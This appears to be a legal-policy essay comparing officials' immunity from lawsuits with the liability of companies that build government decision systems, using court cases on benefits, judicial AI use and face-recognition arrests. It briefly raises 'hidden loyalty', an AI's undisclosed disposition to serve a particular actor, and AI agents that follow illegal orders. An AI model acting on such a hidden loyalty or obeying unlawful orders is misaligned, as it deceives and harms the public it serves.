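# Official immunity, builder liability and the automation of government decisions

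## What is the accountability gap, and which way could it push?

In the United States, judges, police officers, caseworkers and other officials have strong legal protection against personal lawsuits over their decisions. Companies that build software to make or guide the same decisions don't have that protection by default. The accountability gap is the difference between the legal consequences an official faces for a bad decision and those the system's builder faces for the same decision. An official is anyone who exercises public power, from a caseworker to the head of an agency. A builder is the company or people who design, train or supply a decision system, and an agency that writes its own software is both builder and user.

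The gap could affect how readily governments automate authority, which means letting a system make, or in practice determine, decisions that the law gives to officials. So it could also affect how much harm a hidden loyalty could do. A hidden loyalty is an AI system's undisclosed disposition to advance a particular actor's interests.

Other writers use similar phrases for different things. Crawford and Schultz's *AI Systems as State Actors* (2019) describes an "accountability gap" in which nobody answers for a government algorithm, because agencies say they cannot be responsible for something they do not understand. DeBardeleben's *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* (2026) contrasts a human operator, whose career can suffer for a bad decision, with an AI system that has no career to lose. Masley's *It's much easier to hold computers accountable* argues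 that this sort of contrast gets things backwards, because engineers can monitor and reprogram software far more thoroughly than anyone can reform a person, and a large company is easier to identify and pressure than an anonymous wrongdoer. Masley may well be right about correction, but the gap between official and builder is about who pays or faces punishment, and a company can fix its software promptly without compensating the people it harmed.

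### A benefit wrongly stopped

In a hypothetical case, a disabled woman receives $500 a month from a state programme. A caseworker misreads a form and stops the payments, and nobody notices for four months, leaving her $2,000 short. Who can she sue, could anyone be prosecuted, and who pays?

She might ask a court for damages (money from the defendant to compensate for harm) or an injunction (an order to do something or stop doing it). Her main federal route to either is Section 1983, a statute that lets people sue those who violate their federal rights while acting with state authority. The text, as the University of Iowa's *Civil Rights (Section 1983, 1988)* reproduces it, applies to "every person" who does so and doesn't mention immunity for caseworkers, which courts added.

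The caseworker's defence is qualified immunity, which protects an official from damages unless she violated a clearly established right. *Policing the Police*, a briefing by the Congressional Research Service, the research staff of the US Congress, describes a two-part test. The facts must amount to a constitutional violation, and the right must have been clearly established at the time. If either part fails, the claim fails, and the official is spared the lawsuit as well as the damages. According to the Congressional Research Service (2023), the Supreme Court aimed to hold officials to account for irresponsible conduct without harassing those who make reasonable mistakes, and the Court has said that the immunity covers "all but the plainly incompetent or those who knowingly violate the law". The doctrine is best known from police cases, but the Institute for Justice's *The Controversy Over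 Qualified Immunity* traces it to a 1982 dispute over whether two Nixon aides had conspired to get a government employee fired. Welfare officials can use it as readily as police officers. Our caseworker may not even need it, because carelessly misreading a form is not usually a constitutional violation.

If a judge had made the mistake, the protection would be even stronger. Absolute immunity is complete protection from damages suits for certain functions, such as judging, even when the official acted maliciously. *XIV. Personal Capacity Claims* (2015), a chapter of the American Bar Association (ABA) practice guide, says judges, prosecutors, witnesses and legislators may claim it, while executive and administrative officials generally have only qualified immunity. The protection depends on the function, not the job title, so it does not cover a judge who unconstitutionally fires an employee,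 which is an administrative act (Nahmod Law, 2025). Another chapter of the ABA guide, *III. Absolute Immunity* (2015), reports that courts justify the doctrine on the grounds that fear of damages may make officials timid and that defending lawsuits takes them away from their work. *Absolute Judicial Immunity Applies* (Berman, 2026) describes a case in which a federal court applied the doctrine to a judge accused of issuing a ruling made wholly by AI. Section 1983 also restricts injunctions against judges for judicial acts.

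The woman could try to sue the state itself, but sovereign immunity bars suits against a government without its consent. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Edelman v. Jordan* (1974) involved a situation close to hers. John Jordan said that Illinois had left his application for disability benefits untouched for almost four months, when federal rules allowed 45 days. A trial court ordered state officials to meet the deadlines in future and to pay everyone the benefits they had wrongly withheld. The Supreme Court threw out the back payments but left the order about future conduct in place. Jordan had sued officials and not Illinois, but the money could only come from the state's general revenues, and the Court saw no real difference between that and damages against the state. So a federal court might restart the woman's $500 a month, but it would not order the state to pay back the $2,000.

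Criminal liability is the exposure of a person or company to prosecution and punishment, usually only on proof of a guilty state of mind. Neither qualified nor absolute immunity stops a prosecutor, since both concern damages suits. Still, an honest misreading is not a crime. Taking a bribe to stop the payment would be. Unless the state's own appeals process restores the arrears, then, the woman bears the loss herself. (When a suit against an official does succeed, the employer often pays.)

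Now suppose that the state has bought a decision system from a company, and a faulty rule in the software stops the same payment. The state and any official who approved the result keep their immunities, but the woman could now sue the builder too. She could claim negligence, which means that the builder owed her a duty of care, breached it, and so caused her an injury that the law recognises. Or she could claim under product liability, which makes a commercial seller pay for injuries from a defective product even if it took every care. Both definitions follow the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law* (2023), which also explains that an employer is liable for what its employees do wrong in the course of their work, so the company would be liable as well as its engineers. She could sue the builder under Section 1983 only if a court treated it as a state actor, a private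 party that counts as the government for constitutional purposes, as Crawford and Schultz want courts to do.

These claims are weaker than they look. A stopped benefit is a purely financial loss, and the Congressional Research Service notes that courts have been less willing to hear negligence claims for such losses than for physical injury or property damage. Hyperdimensional's commentary *How Should AI Liability Work* says that waivers and business models have also shielded software in general from liability, but predicts that AI will change this. Like misreading a form, making a design error is not a crime. For honest mistakes, the accountability gap is therefore a gap in civil liability, and its size depends on the kind of harm.

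When wrongdoing is deliberate, however, prosecutors can pursue a corrupt caseworker or an engineer who sabotages a system, but not the system itself. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) points out that subordinates who fear prosecution have a reason to refuse an illegal order, while an AI agent built only for loyalty has none. Replacing a caseworker with software therefore removes a person who might have refused, regardless of how it affects the chances of a lawsuit.

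### From advice to automatic decision

How much of this applies in a given case depends on what the software does. At one end, it gives advice. Insight, one of three AI tools that the US Social Security Administration built (Engstrom 2024, *The Automated State*), catches errors in judges' draft decisions on disability benefits, but the judge still decides. Further along, the software makes a recommendation about a particular person, which an official accepts or rejects. Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm this way to help staff decide whether to investigate a household after a report of child abuse. At the far end, the system decides, and its output takes effect unless somebody objects. Michigan's MiDAS came close to this when it wrongly flagged thousands of unemployed people for fraud and they had only a few days to answer.

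A system's technical sophistication has little to do with where it falls on this range. Engstrom stresses that many of the notorious failures involved no machine learning, only hard-coded if-then rules that someone could have printed out and read. A New York City task force on automated decisions spent weeks on whether its remit included Excel. One proposed federal statute avoided that question by covering any computational process that "makes a decision, or facilitates human decision making". This wording covers the whole range, and Engstrom complains that such definitions take in nearly everything a modern government does.

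A recommendation can also easily become a decision without anyone announcing it. An official who approves 400 recommendations in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, and cannot be reading many files. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) treats approvals at an impossible pace, and officials who never override the system, as evidence that meaningful human oversight is missing. In such cases the software in practice makes decisions that are formally the official's, so automating authority has to include both recommendations and decisions. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute, summarising a report by the privacy group EPIC, makes the same observation about procurement, noting that agencies buy AI systems much as they buy other products, even though these systems displace officials' discretion.

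An official's signature matters to the accountability gap because it puts an immune person between the builder and the citizen. When a system recommends instead of deciding, the builder can argue that its product only advised, and the official can argue that any reasonable person would have trusted the product, though neither argument is certain to succeed.

### Three rival hypotheses

One view, which can be called the deterrence hypothesis, is that the gap slows automation. Automating a decision moves it from a caseworker, who cannot be made to pay damages, to a company, which can, so companies would charge more or stay away. The best statement of this reasoning is in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Boyle v. United Technologies Corp* (1988). A Marine helicopter copilot had survived a crash but drowned, allegedly because the escape hatch opened outwards against the water, and a jury had awarded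 his father $725,000 from the manufacturer. Justice Scalia wrote for the majority that a contractor facing this kind of liability will either "decline to manufacture the design specified by the Government" or "raise its price". This is a judge's economic reasoning about military hardware rather than a measurement, but it is plausible.

The cover hypothesis points the other way. Officials decide whether to buy a system, and they already have immunity, so they face no more liability for its mistakes than for their own. They also gain blame cover, the protection from criticism that a decision-maker gets by following a system's recommendation. A caseworker who cuts off a disabled woman's benefits has to explain herself to her supervisor and perhaps to a newspaper. If the software flagged the file, she can blame the software. Crawford and Schultz report a clear example of blame cover, in which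 agencies offer the excuse that they do not understand the system. Blame cover can also work at the level of policy. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* includes a warning that an opaque system can disguise political choices that voters and legislators ought to make. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, give a more general reason to take the hypothesis seriously. Builders and agencies act on the public's behalf but have interests of their own, and both can use secrecy about a system to avoid answering for their choices.

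A serious objection is that people who work alongside machines sometimes attract blame instead of shedding it. *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which liability falls on the nearest human operator, who had little control over what happened. Immunity would protect a caseworker from paying damages, but not from dismissal or criticism in the press. Officials who expect to be blamed in this way have a reason to resist automation, though the agency head who signs the contract and the caseworker who uses the system may differ in how much blame they expect.

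Finally, the gap may be mostly an illusion. According to this cancellation hypothesis, contracts and court doctrines remove so much of the builder's exposure that neither side has much to fear. Jones Walker, a law firm, reports that AI vendors' commercial contracts commonly cap what the vendor can owe and require the customer to indemnify it, meaning to pay its legal losses. *Boyle* itself ended with a contractor defence, one of the doctrines that protect a private company for work done as the government directed. If these protections work as well for government suppliers, motives other than liability will decide what gets automated. *Technology and Public Law* names cost-saving, efficiency and the wish to be at the forefront of technology. In Engstrom's account, the Social Security Administration was responding to a backlog of cases and to embarrassment that some of its judges granted benefits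 10% of the time and others 90%, and it seems not to have been thinking about lawsuits.

### The arithmetic of one bad design

An invented example shows how much turns on a few numbers. A builder expects to make $5 million profit from a contract to screen benefit claims. One design error in the system would wrongly accuse 20,000 people, each of whom would suffer $2,000 of harm, for a total of $40 million. (The number of people is realistic: Engstrom cites a Dutch system that wrongly accused 20,000 families of benefits fraud. The dollar figures are only for illustration.)

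Let *p* be the chance that the builder ends up paying for the error in full. It combines the chance that the error happens with the chance that the victims then win, so a 50% chance of the error and a 25% chance of losing in court give a *p* of 12.5%. The builder's expected profit is

$5 million − *p* × $40 million,

which reaches zero when *p* = 5/40, or 12.5%. Above that the contract is not worth having. If instead the builder's liability stops at $1 million, the worst possible outcome is a profit of $4 million, and the contract is worth having whatever *p* is.

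| Chance that the builder must pay | Expected profit with full liability | Expected profit with a $1 million cap |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | $3 million | $4.95 million |
| 12.5% | $0 | $4.875 million |
| 25% | −$5 million | $4.75 million |
| 100% | −$35 million | $4 million |

Any cap below $5 million has the same effect, even if no contract sets it. A start-up with $1 million in assets can lose at most $1 million, because it can go bankrupt, so full liability would deter large, solvent companies before it deterred those with few assets.

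If 200 caseworkers with immunity made the same 20,000 errors, 100 each, the harm would still be $40 million. Each caseworker would have caused $200,000 of it and would expect to pay nothing. The victims would also find it harder to complain, because they would have to prove 200 people's separate mistakes instead of one faulty design. Appeals might help individual victims, but Engstrom notes that challenges to single benefit decisions do little to fix systemic problems.

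Builder liability can keep out software that would reduce harm. Suppose the software makes half as many errors as the caseworkers, 10,000 instead of 20,000. The potential bill falls to $20 million and the break-even chance rises to 25%. With a *p* of 30%, the builder still declines the project, so the public keeps the 200 caseworkers and suffers $20 million of avoidable harm. This happens because liability makes the builder take account of the harm it causes, while nobody makes the caseworkers do the same.

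At 12.5% the builder gives up only if the price is fixed. As Scalia noted, it can also ask for more. Let *L* be the builder's expected legal bill, *s* the agency's saving from using the system at the original price, and *b* whatever blame cover is worth to the officials who decide, in dollars of public money they would spend to get it. The two sides can find a price that suits both whenever

$5 million + *s* + *b* > *L*.

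With full liability and a *p* of 20%, *L* is $8 million. The builder needs another $3 million, and the agency will pay it if its savings plus the value its officials place on cover total more than that.

The three hypotheses differ on the size of these terms. The deterrence hypothesis is that *L* is large, the cover hypothesis is that *b* is large, and the cancellation hypothesis is that both are small and *s* determines the outcome. An indemnity from the agency complicates the cancellation hypothesis because it moves *L* from the builder to the agency, which could be just as reluctant to pay. Deterrence disappears only if the money comes from someone else's budget, or if the officials who sign the contract do not expect to be there when the claims arrive.

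### What to look for

If deterrence is the main effect, we should expect automation to come first where mistakes do little harm or are hard to sue over, such as delayed payments, and last where they injure people or put them in jail. We should also expect builders to prefer selling advice, leaving the decision and the signature to an official, and to charge more when their legal exposure is greater. Agencies would likely also write more of their own software than cost alone would justify, because a state agency that builds its own software is covered by sovereign immunity.

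Officials who wanted cover from blame would choose almost the opposite set of decisions. They need no protection from criticism over a routine address change, so they would want systems for decisions that end up in the newspapers, such as fraud accusations, bail and child removal. They would prefer systems that make recommendations, which leave their formal authority intact but let them cite the system in their defense. They would seldom override a recommendation, because they would share the blame for following a bad one but bear it alone for rejecting a good one. If the crumple zone is real, these patterns should be clearer among the managers who choose systems than among the front-line staff who use them.

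Under cancellation, automation should follow caseload volume and labour costs. We should expect agencies to automate large, repetitive caseloads first and to fully automate decisions wherever the law allows, since a human signature costs money and brings no benefit. A change in the liability rules should make little difference.

Governments often keep a human in the loop, but this is almost no help in telling deterrence from cover, even though it is commonly read as caution about legal risk. A builder afraid of lawsuits and an official looking for an excuse would both choose software that makes a recommendation for a human to sign. High-stakes decisions are better evidence, because deterrence should keep software out of them and cover should bring it in. Changes in what builders charge, or refuse to sell, when their liability changes are also more informative.

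## Does an official stay protected when a machine makes the decision?

T. Matthew Phillips, a California lawyer going through a divorce in Nevada, filed five motions. Judge Mari Parlade denied them together as frivolous because they lacked a phrase the local rules require, "memorandum of points and authorities". Phillips said the phrase was there, but not in capital letters. As Yona recounts in *No Can Sue*, he took this as proof that AI had checked the motions for the capitalised phrase and that the judge had never looked at the result. He sued her in federal court.

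In *Phillips v. Parlade*, decided on 12 August 2026, Judge Gloria Navarro rejected two arguments against absolute immunity for a judge. The immunity covers judicial acts, and Phillips argued that a ruling "without any discretionary human thought" is not one. He also argued that a judge who delegates all of her decision-making is acting in the "clear absence of all jurisdiction", a recognised exception to the immunity. Courts use four factors to decide whether an act is judicial, which Berman quotes from Navarro's decision: whether the act is a normal judicial function, whether the events occurred in the judge's chambers, whether the controversy centred on a case pending before the judge, and whether the events arose from a confrontation with the judge in her official capacity. Issuing a ruling is a normal judicial function, Phillips's case was pending before Parlade, and he didn't allege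 that anything happened outside her chambers. He cited no authority for his jurisdiction argument. Navarro dismissed the suit with prejudice, so he cannot file it again.

None of the four factors concerns how the judge reached her decision, so Phillips would have lost even if all his allegations were true. The main precedent against him was *Stump v. Sparkman* (1978), in which the Supreme Court protected an Indiana judge who had approved the sterilisation of a 15-year-old girl without a hearing and without anyone telling her. If that approval was a judicial act, signing a chatbot's answer would seem to be one too.

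Phillips has other remedies. Eugene Volokh, a law professor who discussed the case at Reason, notes that a litigant can challenge a judge's use of AI through an appeal, a petition for a writ of mandamus (a higher court's order that a judge do her duty), or disciplinary proceedings. These might reverse the ruling or end a judge's career, but they won't compensate the litigant.

The case was a poor test of the principle. Berman points out that nothing in the decision supports the claim that Parlade used AI. According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Nevada's *Order to Show Cause* (2025), it was at least the tenth federal case Phillips had brought over state-court matters, and he had won none of them. The ruling also doesn't bind other judges, because it came from a trial court. A litigant with a good lawyer and a log of the judge's prompts would get a more careful hearing, but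 probably the same result.

Absolute immunity has limits that matter for automation. A chief judge who chooses an AI product for the whole courthouse is probably acting as an administrator, like a judge who fires an employee, and would have only qualified immunity. Absolute immunity also doesn't prevent criminal prosecution. Hannah Dugan, a Milwaukee judge, claimed it against a federal indictment that accused her of directing a man out through a non-public jury door while immigration agents were at the courthouse. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Wisconsin refused to dismiss the charges in *USA v. Hannah Dugan* (2025).

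### Why an unfamiliar tool helps the official

Most officials are not judges and have to rely on qualified immunity. Suppose a detective arrests a man because face recognition software wrongly matched him to a security video. The man sues under Section 1983, and the detective claims immunity. To defeat that claim, the man must show both that the detective lacked probable cause (reasonable grounds to believe the man had committed a crime) and that existing law had given the detective "fair warning". In the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Order Granting Defendant’s Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), Judge Judith Levy explains that fair warning requires controlling law or a "robust consensus" of persuasive cases, and that the plaintiff usually needs an earlier case with similar facts.

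A recent Supreme Court decision suggests how similar an earlier case must be before an official loses immunity. A Vermont police officer had used a painful wristlock to remove a protester from the state capitol, and an appeals court thought its own precedent had already put him on notice. The justices reversed in March 2026 because reasonable officials would not read the law as forbidding a "routine wristlock", according to Bloomberg Government's *Justices Reverse Appeals Court on Qualified Immunity for Officer* (2026). Since even precedents about wristlocks didn't settle that case, a precedent about an unreliable informant may not settle one about unreliable software.

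New technology helps officials because the first people to misuse a tool can't have had a precedent to warn them. Since 2009 the Supreme Court has also let judges skip the question of whether the conduct was unconstitutional and decide only whether the official had warning. A judge who does that leaves no precedent for the next victim, so the problem can repeat. Don Willett, a federal appeals judge whom Cushing quotes on the website Techdirt, complains that the doctrine protects officials "as long as they were the first to behave badly".

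An official's protection depends a lot on how broadly the judge describes the right at issue. Police have long known that they need probable cause for an arrest. If that is the right, a detective who relies on a worthless face match has broken an old rule, even if the software was new. If the right is instead to be free from arrest based on a face match, hardly any officers had been warned of it until the last few years. The Supreme Court usually prefers the narrower description, but trial judges have some room to choose.

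The newness of the software may protect benefits officials less than it protects detectives. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) the Supreme Court held that a state must offer welfare recipients a hearing before it cuts off their payments. An official who lets software stop payments with no notice can argue that no court has considered that particular software, but the duty to offer a hearing is more than half a century old.

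### Three arrests on a computer's word

In 2023 a Detroit detective, LaShauntia Oliver, was looking for a woman involved in a carjacking. A police investigator ran a still from a petrol station video through face recognition software, got 73 candidates and chose one, Porcha Woodruff. The court record contains no explanation of how he chose her. A colleague and a manager confirmed his choice. Another detective then put an eight-year-old mugshot of Woodruff into a photo lineup, where the victim picked her out, and a captain, a prosecutor and a magistrate approved Oliver's request for a warrant. When Oliver saw Woodruff in custody, she realised at once that they had the wrong person, because Woodruff was eight months pregnant and the woman in the video was not.

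Levy ruled for Oliver in August 2025. Oliver did not mention that Woodruff's criminal record listed a tattoo on her upper arm, although the woman in the video had no visible one. Levy thought the omission might have been negligent, but a plaintiff has to show that an officer misled the magistrate deliberately or recklessly.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which was not a party to the case, made the more important argument. Face recognition finds people who look like the suspect, so a witness who sees one of them in a lineup is likely to choose that person even if she is innocent. If so, the lineup did little to confirm the match. Levy found the ACLU's points compelling but could not rule on them, because Woodruff's lawyer had told her that Woodruff was not adopting them. In a footnote she added that Oliver would likely have had qualified immunity anyway, because nobody had produced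 an earlier case that would have warned Oliver against relying on face recognition. The footnote is not a holding, but it is a clear example of how an officer can benefit when a technology is new. Woodruff's lawyer told the Michigan Chronicle that an appeal was under way (*Judge Dismisses Lawsuit Over Wrongful Arrest of Pregnant Detroit Woman*).

Richard Jager, a police officer in Reno, Nevada, had even less evidence. Software at the Peppermill casino had matched Jason Killinger, a UPS driver, to a man the casino had banned for sleeping on the premises. According to Killinger's account in Our Town Reno's *City of Reno Now Faces Possible Liability*, he offered several IDs, a pay stub and his vehicle registration, all in his own name, and Jager accused him of getting a false licence from a friend at the motor vehicle department. Jager's body camera recorded him saying that "a reasonable and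 prudent person" would trust the software and the photos, which is close to the legal standard. Fingerprints later cleared Killinger.

In January 2026 Jager testified that the arrest should never have happened, because a match needs corroboration and he had none, according to the amended complaint quoted in Biometric Update's *Lawsuit alleges systemic misuse of facial recognition by Reno police*. Judge Miranda Du gave him qualified immunity for the arrest anyway, but Killinger is still suing him for malicious prosecution, excessive force and fabrication of evidence. She also let Killinger add the city as a defendant. Cities have no qualified immunity, but they are liable only for their own policies, customs or poor training. The casino, which used the software, settled for an undisclosed sum.

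The third case had the opposite outcome. Ryan Kilmer, a detective in Florence, Kentucky, allegedly identified Alain Vizcay Osorio as a cheque fraudster from a face match alone. Osorio later showed that he had not been at the bank. In November 2026, according to ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026), Judge S. Chad Meredith denied Kilmer qualified immunity at this stage, holding that police can't arrest someone on "an uncorroborated conclusion by AI" alone. Kilmer denies wrongdoing and may still win once a court has heard the evidence.

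Different judges decided the two cases, which may partly explain why Jager would get immunity and Kilmer would not, but the facts also differ. Florence's written policy, according to the complaint, treated a match only as a lead. Reno had no policy, its officers customarily accepted matches from reputable businesses, and Jager's sergeant told him over the phone to make the arrest. Kilmer had also applied for a warrant, and Meredith saw good reason to think Kilmer would not have got it if he had explained how he identified Osorio. Department policy doesn't formally decide what the Constitution requires, but it is bound to affect what a reasonable officer would think. If it did so here, an agency that trains its staff to trust the software strengthens their personal immunity but worsens its own legal position, at least if it is a city.

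Mistaken arrests happen without software too, and officers don't always get immunity for them. The Institute for Justice's *Broward County Officers Not Entitled to Qualified Immunity* (2025) describes a Florida ruling against deputies who overlooked obvious evidence that they had the wrong woman. She spent three days in jail. Her case and Killinger's are only two cases, from different courts, so they can't establish that the software caused the different outcomes.

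### How long does novelty last?

Levy's footnote lists the courts whose decisions can give officers fair warning, including trial courts in the same appeals circuit. Michigan and Kentucky share a circuit, so a Detroit detective who makes an arrest next year on a face match alone will find it harder to claim she had no warning. But precedents accumulate slowly when few cases reach a ruling. CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports just over a dozen wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years, and some of the victims settled.

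Each new kind of tool may also leave the law unsettled again. *Watch Footage of the Flock Search a Judge Ruled Unconstitutional* (Koebler, October 2026) reported on a police search using licence plate readers sold by the company Flock, which began when an officer saw a woman drive past and looked her up. Weeks earlier, Reason's *No warrant, no suspicion, no problem* (2026) had criticised courts for approving warrantless Flock searches. When judges disagree like this, officers can expect immunity, since the Supreme Court has said it would be unfair to make police pay damages for choosing the losing side.

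Officials lose much of this advantage if they hide what the software did. The rule against misleading a magistrate dates from the 1970s and applies to any evidence. Robert Dillon, a Florida crabber, is suing over a face match that led to his arrest for a crime in a city he had never visited. According to the ACLU's *Florida Man Sues Police Over Wrongful Arrest* (2026), the police concealed evidence that he could not have committed the crime. *ACLU Ohio files amicus brief* alleges that Cleveland police hid their use of face recognition when they asked for a search warrant in a murder investigation. An officer who discloses the match and still gets a warrant is in a much stronger position, because a warrant that looks valid is generally a complete defence. The magistrate who signed it has absolute immunity.

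The government can still lose a case after disclosing that it used AI. *Judge releases DUI suspect after reading AI-assisted police report disclosure* (Henderson, 2026) reports that an Arizona judge found no probable cause to hold a drunk-driving suspect after learning that the arresting officer had used an AI tool to write the report. The suspect's release affects the police and prosecutors, but it doesn't require the officer to pay anything personally.

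### Federal officers are harder to sue

Congress has passed no equivalent of Section 1983 for federal officers. In *Bivens v. Six Unknown Named Agents* (1971), the Supreme Court let a man seek damages from federal narcotics agents directly under the Constitution. By 1980 it had allowed two more kinds of claim, one over the firing of a congressman's assistant because she was a woman and one over a prisoner's medical care. It has refused to add any more since. Under *Egbert v. Boule* (2022), judges must reject a new kind of claim if there is any reason to think Congress is better placed to create the remedy. A suit over an AI system's decision would almost certainly be a new kind of claim.

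*Schweiker v. Chilicky* (1988) shows what this would mean for the disabled woman whose payments stopped, if her benefits had been federal. Officials had wrongly ended several people's Social Security disability benefits. The claimants later got their benefits back, but the Supreme Court refused to let them seek damages for what they had gone through in the meantime.

A federal employee is not personally liable for ordinary carelessness at work, because Congress made the United States the defendant instead, and the Treasury pays any damages. The government can still avoid liability if the employee was exercising judgement about policy. In *Martin v. United States* (2025), the FBI had raided a family's house in Atlanta by mistake, which the lead agent blamed on his GPS device. The Supreme Court revived the family's claim against the government and told the appeals court to reconsider whether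 the exemption for policy judgements applied.

### Who pays when immunity fails

Qualified immunity rarely gets suits against police officers dismissed. For *How Qualified Immunity Fails* (2017), UCLA law professor Joanna Schwartz examined 1,183 civil rights suits filed against state and local law enforcement in five federal districts over two years. Defendants could have raised qualified immunity in 979 of the cases, but it led to dismissal in only 38, or 3.9% of those. Most suits that fail do so for other reasons, such as weak evidence.

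But this figure understates the doctrine's effect. It omits suits that lawyers declined to bring because they expected to lose on immunity, and cases where the threat of immunity lowered the settlement. In *Oliver v. City of Detroit*, the detective Oliver sued claimed qualified immunity, but the defendants withdrew their motion during settlement talks and the case ended in an agreement in 2024, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse. A count of dismissals on immunity grounds would miss this case, even if the immunity claim affected the settlement amount.

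Schwartz's other finding, that police officers rarely pay any of what plaintiffs recover, is harder to dismiss. For *Police Indemnification* (2014), she collected payment records from 44 of the largest US police agencies for 2006 to 2011. Plaintiffs recovered more than $730 million in about 9,225 cases. Officers contributed in 0.41% of those cases and paid 0.02% of the money. In 37 small and mid-sized departments that she also studied, officers paid nothing. In both groups, employers paid the rest, whether or not a court had denied the officer immunity.

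Payments for face recognition errors seem to follow the same pattern. Biometric Update's *Wrongful arrest in US linked to facial recognition error* reports that a Louisiana sheriff's office agreed to pay $200,000 to Randal Reid, who had spent nearly a week in jail after a false match. If an officer had to pay 0.02% of that amount, the officer's share would be $40.

Schwartz's data are old and cover police, not caseworkers, whose employers may be less willing to pay on their behalf. But in *The Myth of Personal Liability* (2020), she, James Pfander and Alexander Reinert found a similar pattern for federal prison staff. The employees paid nothing in more than 95% of the successful suits the study examined.

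### What an official has to lose

Automating a decision therefore barely changes an official's personal financial risk, which was already small. A caseworker will probably never pay damages for misreading a form or for approving the same mistake made by a computer. This counts against one simple version of the cover hypothesis, in which officials buy software to escape lawsuits. If they want cover, it must be from criticism, discipline or dismissal.

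It also means that fear of personal liability is unlikely to make officials careful about what they buy. Concern for the budget might, because a city can lose a large suit over its training or customs, as Reno may, and its officials then have to find the money. A state agency has sovereign immunity against damages in federal court, so its managers have less reason to worry. If legal risk restrains governments at all, city police departments should be warier of decision software than state benefits agencies.

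## When can the builder of a decision system be sued or prosecuted?

To hold a builder without immunity liable, a person harmed by a decision system must still show that the builder broke a law and that the software caused the harm, even if an official signed the decision. She could claim that the builder violated her constitutional rights, sold a defective product, was negligent or discriminated against her, or she could ask a prosecutor to bring charges. In the United States, no such claim or prosecution appears to have led to a trial verdict against the builder of a government decision system.

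### Treating the builder as the government

To hold a company liable under Section 1983, a claimant must prove that the company was a state actor and that it violated a federal right. Most federal courts also require the violation to come from the company's own policy or custom, so a company isn't liable merely because it employed a wrongdoer. This requirement may be easier to meet when software, rather than an employee, caused the violation. A rule that a company's programmers wrote into a benefits system looks very much like a policy, whereas a company that runs a prison can blame a rogue guard.

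Crawford and Schultz argue that vendors should count as state actors when their systems directly influence government decisions. They examine three tests that courts use to identify state actors.

Under the public function test, a company is a state actor if it was doing something that governments have traditionally and exclusively done. The Supreme Court applies the test strictly, and in 2019 it held that running a public access television channel in Manhattan didn't qualify. But in *West v. Atkins* (1988) it held that a private doctor who treated prisoners under a contract with North Carolina was a state actor, because the state owed the prisoners medical care and they had nowhere else to get it. Crawford and Schultz think the builder of a system that predicts child abuse or future crime is in a similar position to the doctor. A company that sold the prison an X-ray machine would not be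 in that position, and neither would one that sells word processors to a welfare office.

The compulsion test is whether the state forced or strongly encouraged the company to act as it did. For software, that depends on who chose the design and the data. Evidence that the state chose them can also help the builder by supporting a contractor defence.

Under the joint participation test, the company and the agency must have been so entwined that they acted together. In *Blum v. Yaretsky* (1982), a state had written the form that nursing homes used to assess patients, but doctors made the decisions, so the Court found no state action. By analogy, a builder that sells a licence and has no further role is probably not a joint participant, while one that tests, tunes and repairs the system alongside agency staff may be. A federal trial court let constitutional claims proceed against the companies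 behind Michigan's unemployment fraud system, largely on this ground. It dismissed the claims against the companies' employees because nothing tied any of them personally to the harm.

Crawford and Schultz's best practical argument is that suing the builder would give plaintiffs better access to evidence. When Houston teachers challenged the software that scored their performance, they sued the school district, where no one could explain the scores. The builder, SAS Institute, let a single expert inspect the system, at its office, on its laptop, with only a pen and paper for notes. If SAS had been a defendant, the teachers could have demanded information from it under the ordinary rules of litigation, and SAS could have asked the judge to protect its trade secrets.

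Crawford and Schultz concede that their argument fits criminal risk scores less well, because the judge makes the final decision. A builder can therefore reduce its risk of liability by selling software that only advises officials. The argument also covers only constitutional wrongs. The Supreme Court held in *Daniels v. Williams* (1986) that negligence does not violate the right to due process, so a company whose software stops benefits without notice or a hearing is much more exposed to a claim than one whose software miscalculates them. The argument is also of little use against suppliers of federal systems, because in *Correctional Services Corp. v. Malesko* (2001) the Court refused to allow constitutional damages claims against private companies working for federal agencies.

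### Is a risk score a product?

Crawford and Schultz say the case for their approach would be weaker if victims could sue builders under other laws. Product liability is the obvious candidate, because the claimant doesn't have to prove that the company was careless or acted for the state. She has to show that the company supplied a product, that it was defective, and that the defect injured her.

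A man whom a New Jersey court had released a few days earlier allegedly murdered June Rodgers's son. Rodgers sued the foundation responsible for the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a formula that New Jersey uses to estimate the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit another crime if released before trial. A trial judge dismissed her product liability claim, and Krause (2020), in *June Rodgers v. Christopher Christie*, upheld the dismissal for a unanimous panel of the Third Circuit, a federal appeals court. The panel held that the PSA was not a product. Both sides had accepted a standard definition of a product as tangible property distributed commercially, or something similar enough to it. The PSA was a formula, and the foundation didn't distribute it commercially. The panel also thought that strict liability for distributing ideas would raise "serious First Amendment concerns"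 (quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy, a legal blog).

The ruling is not binding precedent, and an ordinary vendor could rely on only part of it, because a company that charges a state for its software is distributing it commercially. The free speech argument is also weaker for software that carries out decisions, since stopping a disabled woman's payments doesn't communicate an idea to anyone, whereas a risk score gives a judge information.

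Rodgers would have had trouble proving causation anyway. She would have had to show that a better score would have kept the man in jail, but the trial judge said the PSA "merely informs a judge's decision", according to *Federal Lawsuit Challenging New Jersey Bail Reform Dismissed* (2019) by Arnold Ventures, the foundation she sued.

Some recent American law is more favourable to claimants. In May 2025 Anne Conway, a federal judge in Florida, allowed product liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI over a teenager's suicide, to the extent that they concerned the app's design rather than the ideas its characters expressed. The victim of a benefits system could use the same distinction to challenge a matching rule that confuses people with similar names. A California statute, AB 316, in force since January 2026, stops anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from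 arguing in defence that the AI caused the harm autonomously, though the claimant must still prove the rest of the claim. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act, a bill that would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

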